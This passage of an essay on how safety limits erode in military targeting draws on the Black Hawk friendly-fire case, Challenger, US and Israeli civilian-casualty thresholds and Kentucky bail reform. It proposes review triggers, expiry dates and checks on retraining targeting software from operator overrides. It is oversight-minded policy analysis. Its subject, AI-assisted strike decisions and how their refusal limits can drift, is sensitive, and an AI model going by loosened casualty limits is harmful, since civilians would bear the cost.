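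Several inquiries examined the accident. One counted 130 human errors that contributed to it, and GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) reviewed the military's earlier investigations for Congress.

Snook, a US Army lieutenant colonel with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, explained the accident in his book *Friendly Fire* as the result of practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". The written rules required fighters to sweep the zone before any other aircraft entered, and all aircraft inside it to use the same radio frequency. Over about three years, the helicopter crews got used to entering first and staying on another frequency, which suited their work. This did little harm while helicopters and fighters seldom met. When they did meet, the fighter pilots were still relying on the written rule, under which no friendly aircraft should have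 been ahead of them.

Drift explains the fighter pilots' surprise better than it explains what they did next. They flew past the helicopters to identify them but misidentified them, which could have happened even with perfect procedures.

A targeting cell could drift in the same way. If the night shift has stopped watching the drone video, this may cause no harm until a day-shift officer fills in one night and approves a strike, assuming someone has watched it.

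### Vaughan's normalisation of deviance

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets failed in the cold. Engineers had found damage to these seals after earlier flights, although the design did not allow for any. Each time, they analysed the damage and judged the risk acceptable, and flights continued. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, because a warning sign had become an expected result.

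The people in Vaughan's account mostly followed NASA's procedures. They changed the standard itself by writing reports, holding reviews and formally accepting the risk. In Snook's account, the written standard stayed the same, but people in separate units gradually departed from it without telling each other.

To find practical drift, a supervisor has to watch people work or compare the log with the written procedure. That comparison won't reveal deviance that has become normal, because the procedure has changed along with the practice. In that case, the supervisor has to check what evidence justified each departure from the original limit.

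The usual evidence that an exception is safe to repeat is weak, because it is only that nothing has gone wrong so far. After 30 exceptions in a row without a disaster, the disaster rate could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. The evidence is weaker still for strikes, because a force may never learn who was in the building, whereas NASA could recover its shuttle boosters and inspect the seals.

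### The 30-casualty threshold in Iraq in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US air commanders needed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's approval for any planned strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. Citing a briefing by the allied air war commander, Gordon (2003), in *U.S. Attacked Iraqi Defenses Starting in 2002*, reported that commanders proposed more than 50 such strikes and all were approved. Business Insider's *After the Iraq invasion, the Pentagon thought it was worth killing* quotes the journalist Andrew Cockburn, who called approval from above "pretty much pro forma".

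A perfect approval rate could also mean that staff had already removed the requests Rumsfeld would have refused. Human Rights Watch's *Conduct of the Air War* has some evidence for this. A senior official at Central Command described a list of 24 to 28 targets with high casualty estimates, which officers briefed up to President Bush. The official said of the wider set of aim points at the start of the review, "Many were thrown out, many were mitigated". US forces hit 20 of the high-casualty targets. The official may have been counting a different set of strikes from the 50 or more in Gordon's report.

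The public record doesn't show whether Rumsfeld's approval was a formality. To judge that, a reviewer would need to know how many proposals staff withdrew or changed because of the threshold. The casualty estimates would also help. If far more strikes had estimates of 28 or 29 than of 31 or 32, planners may have been choosing smaller bombs to stay under the threshold, as it was meant to encourage, or they may have been understating the expected casualties.

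In the same war, repeated failure did not trigger a review. According to Human Rights Watch, US forces launched 50 air strikes at Iraqi leaders and killed none of their intended targets. The four strikes it examined killed 42 civilians. Many of the coordinates came from satellite phones, accurate only to within 100 metres, an area of about 31,400 square metres. Commanders continued the strikes, partly because damage assessment could not keep up with the fighting. Human Rights Watch argued that they should have reassessed the whole set of targets long before the fiftieth strike. If planners had expected even one strike in four to succeed, the chance of ten failures in a row would have been about 6%.

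### Israel's thresholds after October 2023

*Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) reports a New York Times investigation based on dozens of military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, most of them anonymous. At 1 p.m. on October 7, 2023, hours after the Hamas-led attack began, Israel's military leadership issued an order that let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian deaths in each strike. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilians would be hurt. They could sometimes risk up to five civilian deaths, and only rarely 10 or more.

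An order the next day allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. Officials called this a precaution to cap the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, said officers might read it as a quota. The leadership removed the cap two days later. From November it tightened some rules and halved the number of civilians officers could endanger when striking low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat. According to Kingsley, the rules were still far looser at the end of 2024 than before the war.

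The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed. It said its forces had "consistently been employing means and methods that adhere to the rules of law", and that the war was hardly comparable to others because of the scale of the attack, Hamas's tunnels and its fighters' practice of hiding among civilians. Ynet's *IDF changed rules of engagement shortly after October 7 attack, report claims* summarises a senior officer's reasons for the order. The military believed that Israel faced an existential threat and possibly an invasion from Lebanon, and it needed to make thousands of strikes quickly, so it passed down a power that senior commanders normally kept.

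The change in the threshold was a decision, with a date and a reason, but some practices around it look more like drift. A dozen officers recalled that some colleagues became less strict about protocol after the attack. Checking also varied by unit. Some officers would confirm a man as a militant only after hearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that other units required only that a database called Lavender listed him. The military denied that this was its policy and said that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

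A threshold can also change in practice while the official number stays the same. Officers often estimated how many civilians were in a building from phone use across the surrounding neighbourhood, and the military rarely tried to count the dead afterwards. If such estimates are half the true figure, a limit of 20 in practice allows 40, and a force that does not count the dead cannot detect the error.

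### Telling drift from a decision

When a policy drifts, nobody can name the person who changed it, the date or the reason, or ask that person to change it back, as they could if the change had been a decision. Task Force 9's heavy use of self-defence claims in Syria would be an example of drift, if the account of it is right, because nobody had decided that most strikes should skip the normal review.

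Changing a limit by explicit decision is no safer than letting it drift. The Israeli order moved the normal limit to 20 in an afternoon, while the hypothetical command above took four reviews to go from 10 to 20. A procedure for catching drift does not prevent a change that leaders openly want. Protection against a bad decision comes from lawyers, legislators and courts being able to see who made it.

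It can be hard to tell whether a change in who approves strikes also loosens the standard for approving them. In December 2016 the United States let its commander in Iraq, Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, delegate approval of certain strikes to lower levels. The Cipher Brief quoted his spokesman as saying the changes "in no way reflect a lower tolerance for civilian casualties". Whether the standard loosened depends on how the new approvers used their authority, so a force that delegates authority should compare casualty estimates and outcomes before and after the change.

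### How a new default wore off in Kentucky

Kentucky's bail reform is a well-measured case of people returning to old habits after a policy change. In 2011 the state required judges to consult a risk score before setting bail, and made immediate release without a money bond the default for defendants with low or moderate scores. Judges could still depart from that default.

Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that the release rate for these defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the default. It rose by four points, from 63% to 67%, and fell below 63% within a couple of years. The median judge overruled the default about two-thirds of the time. Some judges released more than 70% of these defendants without a money bond, while others released almost none that way.

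An earlier study by the law professor Megan Stevenson, described in The Intercept (2020), measured how often defendants were released without having to post bail, including those who would have got out anyway. That rate rose by 13 percentage points at first, but more than half of the gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. Stevenson said judges "were going back to their prior ways."

Incentives are the most likely reason. Kentucky elects its judges, and voters may punish a judge for releasing someone who then commits a crime, but they seldom notice when a judge jails someone harmless. Stevenson and Doleac contrast Kentucky with New Jersey, where jail populations fell sharply after a bail reform that also used risk scores. In New Jersey, governors who supported the reform appoint the judges. But the reform was also more comprehensive than Kentucky's, so the comparison cannot isolate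 the effect of appointing judges. Interviews with judges in four other large courts, reported in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), also suggest that pressure affects how judges use risk scores. The judges cited scores selectively, to justify punitive decisions that eased pressure from caseloads, legal duties and public scrutiny.

A military that adds a new limit to its targeting software should therefore not judge the limit by its first three months. It should also examine how following the limit affects officers' careers. If commanders still reward the number of targets hit, operators will probably drift back to their old habits, as the judges did.

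### When frequent overrides mean that the rule is wrong

The Kentucky figures do not show that the judges were wrong each time. People may override a rule often because it is a bad rule, as with the hospital allergy alerts, most of which clinicians rightly dismissed. If a command responds to frequent overrides by punishing them, it will see fewer overrides but still have the bad rule. Operators will follow the rule when they shouldn't or get around it without leaving a record, and headquarters will lose its best sign that something is wrong.

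The override rate alone cannot distinguish a bad rule from careless operators. With w, h and f as before (the share of refusals that are wrong, and the shares of wrong and right refusals that operators override),

override rate = h × w + f × (1 − w).

Suppose the override rate climbs from 13.5% to 45% while operators still override 80% of wrong refusals (h). The software may have got worse, so that half of its refusals are wrong, while operators are as careful as before and override 10% of correct refusals (f). In that case about 89% of the overrides are right. Or the software may be unchanged, with 5% of its refusals wrong, while operators have become careless and f has risen to 43%. Then about 9% of the overrides are right.

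Checking the facts behind ten randomly chosen overrides would nearly always show whether the rule is broken or operators are misusing their discretion. A reviewer would expect about nine of the ten to be justified in the first case and about one in the second. The check is a small effort compared with retraining the whole force or keeping a broken rule.

### A procedure for reviewing exceptions

A review needs triggers that do not depend on someone feeling uneasy, because people whose practice has drifted are usually comfortable with it. The numbers in the table are starting points for each force to adjust.

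| Trigger | What it may mean |
|---|---|
| Three overrides of the same map entry in a month | The entry is out of date, or operators are copying each other |
| An emergency procedure handles more than half of all strikes | The exception has become the normal route |
| Twenty requests in a row without a refusal | The approver is a formality, or staff screen requests well |
| Ten strikes of one kind without the intended result | The method of finding targets does not work |
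| Overrides fall sharply after a software update | The software has improved, or has absorbed bad overrides |
| A year since the last review | Possibly nothing, but nobody has looked |

When a unit keeps overriding a limit, whoever issued the limit should decide what to do with it. The unit should give evidence, and somebody with no stake in the mission should argue for keeping the limit. The limit stays in force until the issuer decides. If the delay is dangerous, the issuer can grant a short waiver.

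Every loosened limit, and every exception that outlasts a single strike, needs an expiry date. When the date comes, the old limit returns unless somebody renews the change. Renewals can become a habit too, so each one should require new evidence that the change is safe. The fact that a practice has continued for six months doesn't count as evidence of its safety. A second renewal should also need approval from the next level of authority.

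The review paper should start with the original limit and the reason for it. If the command set its cutoff at 10 because its estimates tended to be too low, the reviewers should ask whether the estimates have improved. Repeatedly exceeding the cutoff does not show that they have. The paper should also show the total change from the original limit. A command could require the original authority, or a superior, to approve anything more than 25% above that limit. In the example that started at 10, the first review could raise the limit to 12 without this approval, but the second would need it to reach 14.4.

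Each change then goes into a record with the old and new limits, the person who decided, the reason, the evidence and the expiry date. Publishing the record lets outsiders notice a trend, but an enemy who knew the exact casualty cutoff could try to keep just enough civilians around a target to exceed it. A force could instead publish that a limit had changed, and in which direction, and give the number to a legislative committee or an inspector with the right clearance. Journalists made the Israeli order of October 7, 2023, public more than 14 months later.

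The last step is to check the training data. Developers should label an override as an operator's action, and use it as a correct answer only if someone independent has checked the facts. They also need a fixed set of test cases with known answers, none of which are used in training. If the old version refuses to strike 98 of 100 working clinics in the test set and the retrained version refuses only 90, the retrained version should not go into use, however much operators like it. If an update permits something that a limit used to block, whoever is responsible for that limit should have to agree, because the update changes policy even if the developer regards it as maintenance.

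### Eleven overrides and an outdated map

One outdated entry for a clinic can produce many overrides, because the software may also advise against strikes on anything close to the building. Suppose one unit overrode the same entry 11 times in a month for this reason. The procedure above would have started a review at the third override.

The officer who manages the no-strike list reads the overrides and finds that all three rely on one informant. She sends a drone and asks the local health authority, through an intermediary if necessary, where the clinic is. Until she has an answer, the warning stays on and each strike still needs its own approval.

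If the drone finds patients, the unit stops at once, and investigators look at what the earlier strikes hit. If the building is empty, the officer still has to find out where the clinic went. Suppose it moved two years ago to a house 600 metres away. Deleting the old entry would stop the overrides but leave the clinic unprotected, so she has to add the new address at the same time.

US forces made a mistake of this kind in Belgrade in May 1999, when an Air Force plane bombed the Chinese embassy and killed three journalists. The intended target was a Yugoslav supply warehouse about 500 yards away. Technology and Society attributes the error partly to faulty maps and a review that failed to catch it. The embassy had moved a few years earlier, and the databases that should have protected it did not have the new address.

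The officer then checks other entries from the same survey, since whoever missed this move may have missed others. If 20 entries date from the same month and four of them are wrong, the whole batch needs checking.

It would be a mistake to loosen the rule for every clinic, for example by treating all entries more than two years old as advisory or by accepting one informant as enough. Either change would have made the unit's 11 overrides unnecessary, but it would also remove protection from clinics that have not moved, based on evidence about a single clinic that did.

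Developers should keep the 11 overrides out of the training data, or label them as map errors. Otherwise the software may learn to treat a clinic as a permissible target when its staff are reported to have left, even if the report is false. The corrected entry for the old building should have a date for its next check, perhaps in a month.
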